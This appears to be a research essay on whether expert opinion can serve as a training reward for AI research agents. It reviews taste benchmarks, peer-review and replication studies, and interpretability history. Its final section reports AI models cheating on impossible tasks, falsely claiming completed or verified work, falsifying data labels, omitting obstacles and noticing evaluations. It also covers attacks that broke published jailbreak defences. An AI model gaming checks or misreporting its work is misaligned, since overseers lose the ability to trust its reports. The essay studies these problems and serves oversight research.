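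Fable 5 also did better when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that it was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% with brief reasoning to 60% with long reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. But strength at other work does not seem to carry over to this task. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

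Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which is more than three standard deviations above chance. Its overall score leaves only about 4 correct answers among the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The researchers agreed especially well on these pairs, at 83%, so unreliable labels probably don't explain the low score.

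Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. The models dwelt on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although their instructions told them not to. Their explanations appeared to rely on the question in 42% of same-question pairs and only 5% of the others. When the researchers removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the same-question pairs.

Eighteen pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but this weakness would matter a lot in training. Reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at the same task, so a company training a model to write proposals would mostly be comparing proposals for the same question. A judge that tends to prefer the worse of two such proposals has a negative J, in the terms of section two, and training on its verdicts would make the proposals worse by the researchers' standard. A company could fix this fault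 by hiding the question, but it would first have to find the fault, which took 90 hours of expert labelling in this case.

### Ten minutes per proposal

The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, so each proposal got about ten minutes. An obvious objection to treating their preferences as expert opinion is that people would normally think for much longer before committing a team to a four-month project. The models had little time too, and usually wrote no more than a few thousand tokens before answering. They also judged alone, so comparing the 77% with the 60% means comparing researchers after a discussion with models that had none. Before their discussions, the researchers did no better than most of the models.

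The recorded discussions suggest which disagreements more time would settle. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably settle most of these, which make up about a third of the total. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about what would happen, such as whether a technique would generalise to new cases, and only an experiment can settle that. In a further 21%, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently, and even a result might not settle those disagreements.

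So TASTE probably understates what careful experts could do. It better reflects the short evaluations a company would probably use for most of its training. Even at one hour per label, 5,000 labels would take one researcher about two and a half years.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

TASTE can show whether a judge shares the preferences of certain researchers. It can't show whether those researchers preferred the better proposals, because nobody carried the proposals out. Agreement does limit how accurate people can be. If two judges disagree about which proposal is better, one of them must be wrong. At 77% agreement they disagree on 23% of pairs, so their average accuracy cannot be higher than:

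1 − 0.23/2 = 88.5%

But agreement sets no useful lower limit. If the judges make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate, each is right with probability q, where:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

This gives q ≈ 0.87, close to the maximum. The same calculation for the 53% agreement before discussion gives about 0.62. If the judges share a bias, however, their accuracy could be as low as 11.5%. Safety researchers read the same papers and often train in the same programmes, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent.

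A judge can agree with experts for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models the aims and results of machine learning papers and asked which of two directions each project should take next. One direction was the authors' suggestion and the other came from a similar paper. The models chose the authors' direction between 45% and 67.5% of the time, counting only cases where they chose it regardless of which direction was listed first. Simply picking the option worded more like the project's description would have scored 80%. If a company rewarded a model for agreeing with the authors, training might well teach it this rule.

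Trehan and Chopra do not treat the direction a paper's authors chose as correct, because many sensible people would have chosen differently. In their small pilot, ten participants gave 95 answers and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. Asking several models instead of one would not necessarily help. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the other paper's direction. We can't tell from the data whether those models had good reasons or share a habit.

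TASTE shows signs of the same problem. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier judgements, the models often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. That could raise a model's agreement with that researcher without improving its judgement of which projects are worthwhile.

### Opinions checked against experiments

Judges can also predict how an experiment will turn out, and researchers can then check the predictions against the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave language models pairs of published ideas with the same purpose, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model, and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 such pairs, gave it a tool for finding related papers and tested it on 1,585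 pairs published after its training data ended. The trained model was right 77% of the time. Strong models without this training did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool.

The 77% measures accuracy, while the same figure for the researchers in TASTE measures agreement. On a set of pairs from language research, the trained system scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%. The experts might have often agreed with one another without being able to predict which idea would win, and a benchmark built from their opinions would then have penalized the more accurate system.

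This is the most encouraging result for using early opinions as rewards. It suggests that a model can learn from past results to predict new ones better than experts working from an idea's description. But the method needs thousands of past comparisons with known winners. Safety research can supply these for questions like which training method makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks, but not for whether an overall safety assessment was right. Accuracy also fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas (some written by AI), which are closer to what a company would need to judge.

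Agents judging their own proposals have done less well. In *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), six models each read recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, working once alone and once as a team. For each experiment, they set a threshold for a positive result and gave the probability of reaching it. They also ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Another model then tried to run all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last. Running them all matters because researchers normally test only the ideas they like, and so never find out whether they were wrong about the others.

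Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192. Always forecasting the usual success rate on the other papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some skill at predicting results. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the written plans did about as well, so reading the paper's code and searching the literature gave the agents no measurable advantage. Averaging the forecasts of six models gave the best score, 0.179.

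The rankings were weaker than the forecasts. Three model auditors judged the finished experiments. An agent's favourite was also the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment that the agent had written down first worked about as well as choosing its favourite. An agent's favourite was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new by the auditors' standards.

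The models tended to favour predictable experiments. The agents' top choices reached their thresholds in 47% of cases and their bottom choices in 29%. Models judging experiments also ranked obvious next steps higher, and they chose an original experiment as the best of five less often than expected by chance. Using such judgements to reward agents would probably push them towards safe, obvious work, much as rewarding average results did in the training experiment in section four.

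Replacing the opinion with a pass or fail would not solve this. On one paper, four sets of proposals included essentially the same experiment, and reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three passed because their threshold was a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed because its threshold was 8. Of all the sound experiments that failed, reviewers still found half informative, usually as evidence against the hypothesis, but a reward for passing would have given these no credit.

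Kanke's forecasts are checked against real outcomes, but the judgements of value all come from models, and two of the three auditors were also among the models being studied. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about whether agents can predict an experiment's result than about whether they can choose a good experiment. Its experiments ran for at most 45 minutes and were unrelated to safety.

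### The same ideas after somebody tried them

Results can change people's opinions in a consistent direction. In an earlier study, researchers in language processing rated ideas without knowing who wrote them, and judged AI-written ideas more novel than those of human experts. For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

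Scores for the AI-written ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI-written ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

The first reviewers had overrated one group relative to the other, which is bias rather than noise. A company that used those early ratings to reward a model would have encouraged whatever made the model's ideas look better than they were. The final scores are still opinions, and the projects were small, but the final reviewers could see what happened when someone tried the idea. Their scores are the closest thing in these studies to a direct test of early opinions about open-ended research.

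In *IDEATASTE*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing, had them write proposals and compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The similarity among the 2026 papers, which was itself low, served as the human level. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models reached about 26% of that level for citing the same literature and 18% for having similar ideas. The models often found the same problems as people but rarely the same solutions.

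A field's later papers reflect what its researchers chose to do, so scoring a model by how well it anticipates them also partly measures agreement. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents, half AI proposals and half human papers, without telling them which was which. Llama 4 Scout had matched the most human ideas, so a company using that measure to choose a research model would have picked it. Yet its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had matched far fewer ideas, but its proposals got 46.9, not far below the human papers' average of 49.5.

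With the models taken together, proposals that resembled a 2026 paper still scored higher for expected success (54) than those that resembled none (47). Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched ideas were mostly weaker, rather than good directions that people had overlooked. That may be right, but nobody carried out those ideas. The reviewers also correctly guessed that a proposal was AI-written 86% of the time, which could have influenced their ratings. The human papers had an advantage too, because researchers tend to abandon projects that fail and publish those that work.

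Citations are another possible standard, but a poor one, because a reward based on them would be biased and late. Trehan and Chopra note that citations depend heavily on an author's reputation and contacts, and take years to accumulate. *TastyBench*, a 2025 attempt to measure research taste by how fast papers gather citations, found that models predicted this badly, and questioned whether citations were a good proxy for taste.

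### Using an opinion as the reward

Even a weak judge could be useful if the mistakes were random. A judge who picks the better of two proposals with probability a has a J of 2a − 1, so one who is right 60% of the time has a J of 0.2. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly with 1/J², so this judge needs about 25 times as many as a perfect judge, and one who is right 77% of the time needs about 3.4 times as many. A model's judgments are cheap enough that a company could easily pay for 25 times as many.

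But the errors in these studies are often systematic. Reviewers overrated AI-written ideas before anyone had tried them, models favoured obvious experiments, and the best model on TASTE tended to rank same-question pairs in the wrong order. *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks* (Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues, June 2026), a study by Anthropic fellows and others, found that a better-informed AI grader could rate proposals as poor even though a weaker grader had scored them near the top. Collecting more opinions of the same kind would not correct systematic errors like these.

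Models do much better when results come back while they work. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design one experiment after another, with a separate agent writing the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the level of the best human expert with less computing time, by a factor of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). Each problem had a score, and most were about making AI more capable, so the comparison with TASTE is loose. But it suggests that a model may be good at learning from experiments and still be poor at judging in advance which research is worth doing.

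A company could test its judges before relying on them by carrying out some of the proposals they had compared. It would need about 194 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that a judge who is right 60% of the time does better than chance, with the same 5% risk of error as in section two. For a judge who is right 77% of the time, it would need only about 25. Kanke's small experiments cost about $3 each, including the cost of proposing them, so testing 194 pairs would cost around $1,200. At the 100 hours per project that people spent in the execution study, the same test would take 38,800 hours, or about 19 years of one person's work.

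The affordable test covers only small experiments, and a judge that passed it might still be wrong about larger projects. TASTE is the only one of these studies in which people judged proposals for safety research, and it has no results to check their judgments against. Carrying out every proposal in its 92 pairs would mean finishing 50 projects of up to four months each. A large company could reasonably pay for this, and the results would show for the first time how often safety researchers correctly predict which of two projects will turn out better. They would not cover proposals about systems that don't exist yet, so there would still be nothing to check judgments of those proposals against.

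## How long errors in human research have lasted

The researchers who judged proposals for TASTE had up to four years of experience in AI safety, and on most proposals they agreed with each other about as often as they would have by chance. Longer experience might help, but only if people find out which of their judgements were wrong.

### When experience makes judgement reliable

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when people should trust an expert's intuition. Gary Klein had studied experts whose quick judgements were impressively good, such as fire commanders who sensed what a burning building was about to do, while Daniel Kahneman had studied professionals who were confident and often wrong. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough that certain signs reliably come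 before certain outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition can be trusted.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. People who forecast political events years ahead don't meet them. Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. Regular and fairly prompt feedback strengthened his trust in a skill he didn't have.

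A person can have expertise in one part of a job and none in another. In alignment research, someone who trains models every day learns within hours whether an odd result came from a bug or from a setting that was too high, so their intuition about such problems is probably worth a lot.

Predicting which of two methods will do better on a benchmark is a less obvious case. The results must be regular enough to learn, because a model that Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained on past comparisons beat chance, while human experts did not. One likely reason is that the experts had less practice. The model learned from about 6,000 comparisons with known winners, and a researcher who finished four projects a year would need 1,500 years to see as many. Researchers also learn from other people's papers, but they seldom predict the results before reading them.

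Other judgements get even less feedback. A researcher who judges an approach to understanding models promising may wait years to find out whether they were right, and one who judges a future system safe may get no usable feedback, because the test that would reveal the error is too dangerous to run.

### Two committees for the same papers

Peer reviewers judge research long before anyone knows how it will turn out. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who were running the machine learning conference NeurIPS, sent 10% of the submissions to two independent committees. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment. The committees disagreed on 25.9% of papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). Leike cites the 77% agreement in the second experiment as evidence that people can judge research.

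In 2014, the committees agreed mainly on what to reject. One accepted 44 of the 166 papers and the other accepted 43, but only 22 papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) similarly found, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, that about half of the papers accepted in 2021 would have changed if the organisers had run the process again. Their analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, so a company that tries to reward only the very best work may choose more arbitrarily too.

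Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, compared the reviewers' scores with the citations that papers had since received, and found no correlation among accepted papers. They also traced 680 rejected papers to where they eventually appeared, and found that those with higher scores had received more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but had struggled to recognize the best work.

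Among the accepted papers, a higher review score did not predict greater later influence, measured by citations, and it took seven years to find that out. Citations are a weak measure of quality, and the accepted papers had similar scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that reviewers will notice degraded work, because such work would look competent and compete with the accepted papers.

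### A hundred psychology studies, repeated

Neither NeurIPS experiment checked whether the papers were correct. To check this in psychology, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. The group reported the results in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015).

Of the original studies, 97 had reported a statistically significant result. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the repeat studies should have found them too. Only 35 of the 97 (36%) did. On average, the effects in the repeat studies were about half as large as in the original papers. About half of the results in cognitive psychology were replicated, compared with about a quarter in social psychology.

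A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. In 2016, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected that some of the replications had departed from the original procedures, which alone could explain some of the failures. Even allowing for this, many findings that had passed review at leading journals were much weaker than they looked, and readers could not tell which ones.

The correction came seven years after publication, though researchers could have run the experiments years earlier. They seldom repeated each other's studies, because journals preferred new findings and a careful repeat did little for anyone's career.

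### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Alignment research has a similar case in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. A neuron is a unit that outputs a single number. Researchers hoped to understand networks by finding out what makes each neuron respond.

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) offered an explanation for such neurons. A network that has to store more concepts than it has neurons may spread each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

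In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to study. It proposed untangling the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a network's activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. The method worked well on a small language model, and Anthropic's announcement of the paper described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science".

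Much of the field followed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), tens of millions of dollars went into interpretability. But in 2024 and 2025, different teams were getting different lists of features from the same model. Features also turned out to be vaguer than they had seemed. For example, one labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text.

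In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Simple linear probes did better, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested several other uses that had looked promising at first, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, and found that simple methods did about as well.

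Comparing the tool with a simple probe took little effort relative to the work it called into question. But few earlier studies had made such comparisons rigorously, as Kantamneni and Engels point out in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Most had used proxy measures, such as how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the network's activity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested that measure on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. A reward based on reconstruction accuracy would have been fairly high for these designs.

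The next reversal concerned the neurons. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) showed that a language model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, which require a second network. On 15 October, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that he and others had misread the original evidence. He thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car. He had seen the images hundreds of times, and says the answer was obvious within seconds once he asked what single thing they might have in common.

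Two more studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

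### What is still disputed about neurons

Researchers still disagree about how wrong the earlier view was. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look mixed to him. The definition matters because a broad enough description can cover almost any collection of inputs.

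In a 2023 project at OpenAI, Cammarata and others could interpret only 1.7% of a model's neurons. He now estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative responses separately. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 90% comes from a newer model, better tools and a different standard. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata returned to the 2023 model with modern AI tools and found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. The sampling error is only about 4 points either way, so chance can't explain the increase, but the change in standard might explain some of it.

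The older ideas may also hold in a narrower form. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix concepts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the network to pack concepts together in the residual stream, the shared channel through which its layers pass information, but not in the neurons. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that sparse autoencoders are still especially good at discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. Neurons have also not clearly passed the practical test that sparse autoencoders failed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

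A company that trained research agents on the field's judgments would have encouraged work on sparse autoencoders from October 2023, and would have had good reason to stop 17 months later, when the Google DeepMind results appeared. An agent that kept studying individual neurons would have looked misguided for most of three years, and might now look like the better researcher. The company would still not know how much credit to give that agent or one that had worked on sparse autoencoders.

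### Defences that failed when others tested them

Errors have come to light much sooner in research on adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers propose defences and report how well they hold up, and other researchers then try to break them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partially, and published their results in February, before the conference took place. More than seven years later, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models. They got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

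Neither group chose its defences at random, so we can't use the counts to estimate what share of all defences fail. But the counts do show how unreliable the original tests were. The developers of a defence could only test it against attacks they thought of, so it could pass every test and still fail against a different attack.

This is one of the more hopeful parts of the record for outcome feedback. The first group produced clear verdicts within weeks, and a company could base rewards on whether a defence survives outside testing instead of on its inventors' own figures. One successful attack proves that a defence has failed, but a defence may survive only because the right attacker has not tested it. Correcting individual papers also did not fix the way researchers tested defences. The field had known since 2018 that inventors' own tests were unreliable, but researchers were still publishing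 defences with the same weakness in 2025.

### Mathematics that a computer can check

Mathematicians can now find some errors much faster. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It withdrew three the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others.

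Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that these proofs covered about 42% of the main results, by the repository's own count. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, put the share of papers with Lean proofs at about 45% in November. A company could reward a checked proof almost immediately, without asking anyone whether it looked convincing.

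People still have to read the rest of the papers, which will take time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean code contain errors, possibly serious ones. The three papers OpenAI withdrew were the ones it knew after a day that it could not quickly repair, so the final number may be higher. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his specialty and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

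Computers can check even extremely long proofs. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, more than any person could read. By the next day, the organisation that develops Lean had run the code through its checker and had full confidence in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026).

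People can misread what a computer-checked proof shows. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's. The computer had confirmed the code within hours, but finding the mismatch took people who understood both the code and the paper.

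In mathematics, this second kind of checking is a small part of the work, because a theorem can usually be stated exactly. Alignment researchers seldom have an exact statement to check. Lean can check that a program meets a written specification, but nobody has written a specification for "this model will not deceive its users" that a computer could check against the model itself. Only people can therefore assess most alignment claims, just as only people could assess whether the Navier–Stokes code matched its paper.

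### Faster researchers, and more of them

AI researchers should be able to remove much of the delay caused by a shortage of labour or motivation. A company can tell agents to repeat every important experiment, whether or not a journal would publish the result. Alignment experiments run on models, so they don't have to wait for human volunteers as psychology experiments do. In the neuron case, AI tools helped Cammarata re-examine an old model. A company could also have agents compare each new tool with the simplest alternative from the start, a comparison that came 17 months late for sparse autoencoders.

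Working faster shortens the life of an error only if more research exposes it. An error that comes to light once 300 papers have relied on it would last three years at 100 such papers a year and 11 days at 10,000 a year, but 300 papers would need fixing in both cases. Other errors are exposed only by events that extra papers don't bring about, such as the arrival of a more capable model on which a method fails. If an error of this kind lasts three years, the faster field will have built 30,000 papers on it instead of 300.

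The neuron case seems to have involved both kinds of delay. More agents would probably have compared sparse autoencoders with probes sooner. It is harder to say whether they would have noticed the V shape. Cammarata saw it within seconds once he asked the question, but he and many other researchers had looked at the same pictures for years without asking it. Thousands of agents might have asked it early, or they might all have accepted the published papers' description of the neuron as a mixture.

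That possibility matters because many of these corrections came from people with a different starting point or a different interest, such as a rival laboratory or researchers trying to break a defence. The agents' near-identical methods for reducing sycophancy suggest that copies of a single model are less varied than human research groups. A company could use models from several developers, but those models are trained on much of the same literature. Cammarata's own reversal shows that correction doesn't always require an outsider.

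The number of expert readers will not grow as fast as the research. If a field's experts can closely examine 500 papers a year, they can cover all of its output at 500 papers but only 5% at 10,000. The mathematicians already faced this problem in October, when OpenAI's list of summaries alone ran to about 40 pages. AI reviewers could read the rest, but people would then depend on them to notice the kinds of errors that the AI authors had missed.

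The figures above probably also make research look quicker to correct than it is, because they include only errors that somebody eventually found. Most of those errors seem to have been honest mistakes, and they left claims that others could test, whereas a withheld idea leaves no claim to test.

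## What AI systems in use report about their own work

A company that hands research to AI agents will learn about most of it from the agents' own reports. If an agent doesn't report a failed experiment or a skipped step, the company may have no other way to find out. AI models already report on their work to users, and developers have begun to test how honest those reports are.

Reinforcement learning could reward dishonest reports. Companies train models heavily on tasks that a program can check, and Greenblatt remarked on the Dwarkesh Podcast that much of AI research and development suits this kind of training. Other tasks need a grader who reads a report. Suppose the grader gives a reward of 0.2 for an honest account of unfinished work, 1 for a convincing claim to have finished, and 0 for an unconvincing one. A false claim then gets a higher reward on average than an honest account if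 the grader catches fewer than 80% of false claims. A good test suite may catch nearly all false claims about a program, but someone reading a report on an open-ended project could easily miss half.

The best public evidence on whether models have learned to do this comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model.

### Tasks with no honest solution

The 45% cheating rate for Claude Opus 4.7 in section one comes from a test of impossible programming tasks without special instructions. According to All Things How, the rate fell to 12.5% when the instructions discouraged cheating. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* also gives Anthropic's figures for an older model, and *Reward Hacking* gives those for Claude Mythos Preview.

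| Model | Cheating rate, no special instructions | Cheating rate, instructions against cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 attempts. With 40 attempts, a rate of 45% would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so Mythos Preview's lower rate in the first column could be due to chance. The difference between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the second column is probably not due to chance.

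Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, describes the model as finding ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back. This is compatible with the 45% figure. Checking helps a model when it can still fix its mistakes, but on an impossible task the model can only learn from its checks that it has failed.

A model that cheats might still admit it afterwards, so a cheating rate doesn't measure honesty in reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a closer measure from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 did not behave deceptively in any of Apollo's other tests of this kind, so the increase seems to have been specific to a task it couldn't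 finish.

Most coding tasks do have a solution, so neither test shows how often these models cheat or lie in ordinary programming. Research is more like these two tests, since many methods don't work and many hypotheses are false. An agent that spends months on a lie detector and finds that the detector does no better than guessing is in much the same position as a model that can't get its code to pass.

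### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's later models have not become steadily more or less honest. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, often left cheating out of its summaries for users, even though its written reasoning described the strategies as cheating. In one case from OpenAI's system card, the model updated a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it hadn't.

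GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In final reports on coding tasks, Sol made misleading statements, such as false claims to have completed or verified something, four times as often as Astra. In the other test, the model needed a search tool that wasn't available, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to tempt the models into dishonesty and left out the standing instructions that normally discourage it, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

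Apollo also tested both models on a simulated research project about AI welfare. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. But when testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or failed to correct them.

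Astra may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. In 41% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 51% at the highest, its written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that it was or wasn't aligned.

In another test, closer to normal use, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had each model write a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools. An automated monitor flagged minor problems in 13.6% of Astra's turns and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This category is broader than dishonest reporting, but OpenAI's examples of it include overstated confidence and overclaimed success.

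The improvement didn't last, and in late September OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it had also become better at completing complex tasks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to find the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

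Feedback worked in this case. OpenAI measured a fault, withheld the model and had a plausible way to train the fault away. But its testers could measure the fault only because they could compare the model's reports with what it had actually done.

GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol came out on 17 November. According to the system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The quoted passage doesn't give the size of the increase.

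GPT-6.2 Astra may leave difficulties out of its reports simply because it writes concisely. OpenAI's guide for developers describes the model as "more concise and direct by default than earlier models", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. But someone deciding whether to rely on an experiment needs to know about the difficulties, whatever the reason for leaving them out. OpenAI lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on.

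Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 percentage points on a benchmark of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. We would expect better results and less complete reports if training rewarded results more reliably than candour. But GPT-6 Astra was both more capable and more honest than its predecessor, so honesty doesn't have to decline as capability improves.

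### One researcher's experience

None of these tests compares a model's honesty on tasks that are easy to check with its honesty on similar tasks that are hard to check. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), an essay based mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, gives the most detailed account of that difference. He found that the models often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and tasks whose results a program couldn't easily check.

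Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper on language models and test some further ideas. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. Models tended to skip the trickier parts, where a reader couldn't immediately see whether the work was complete. When Greenblatt asked directly whether the model had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Opus 4.6 was better but still had the problem.

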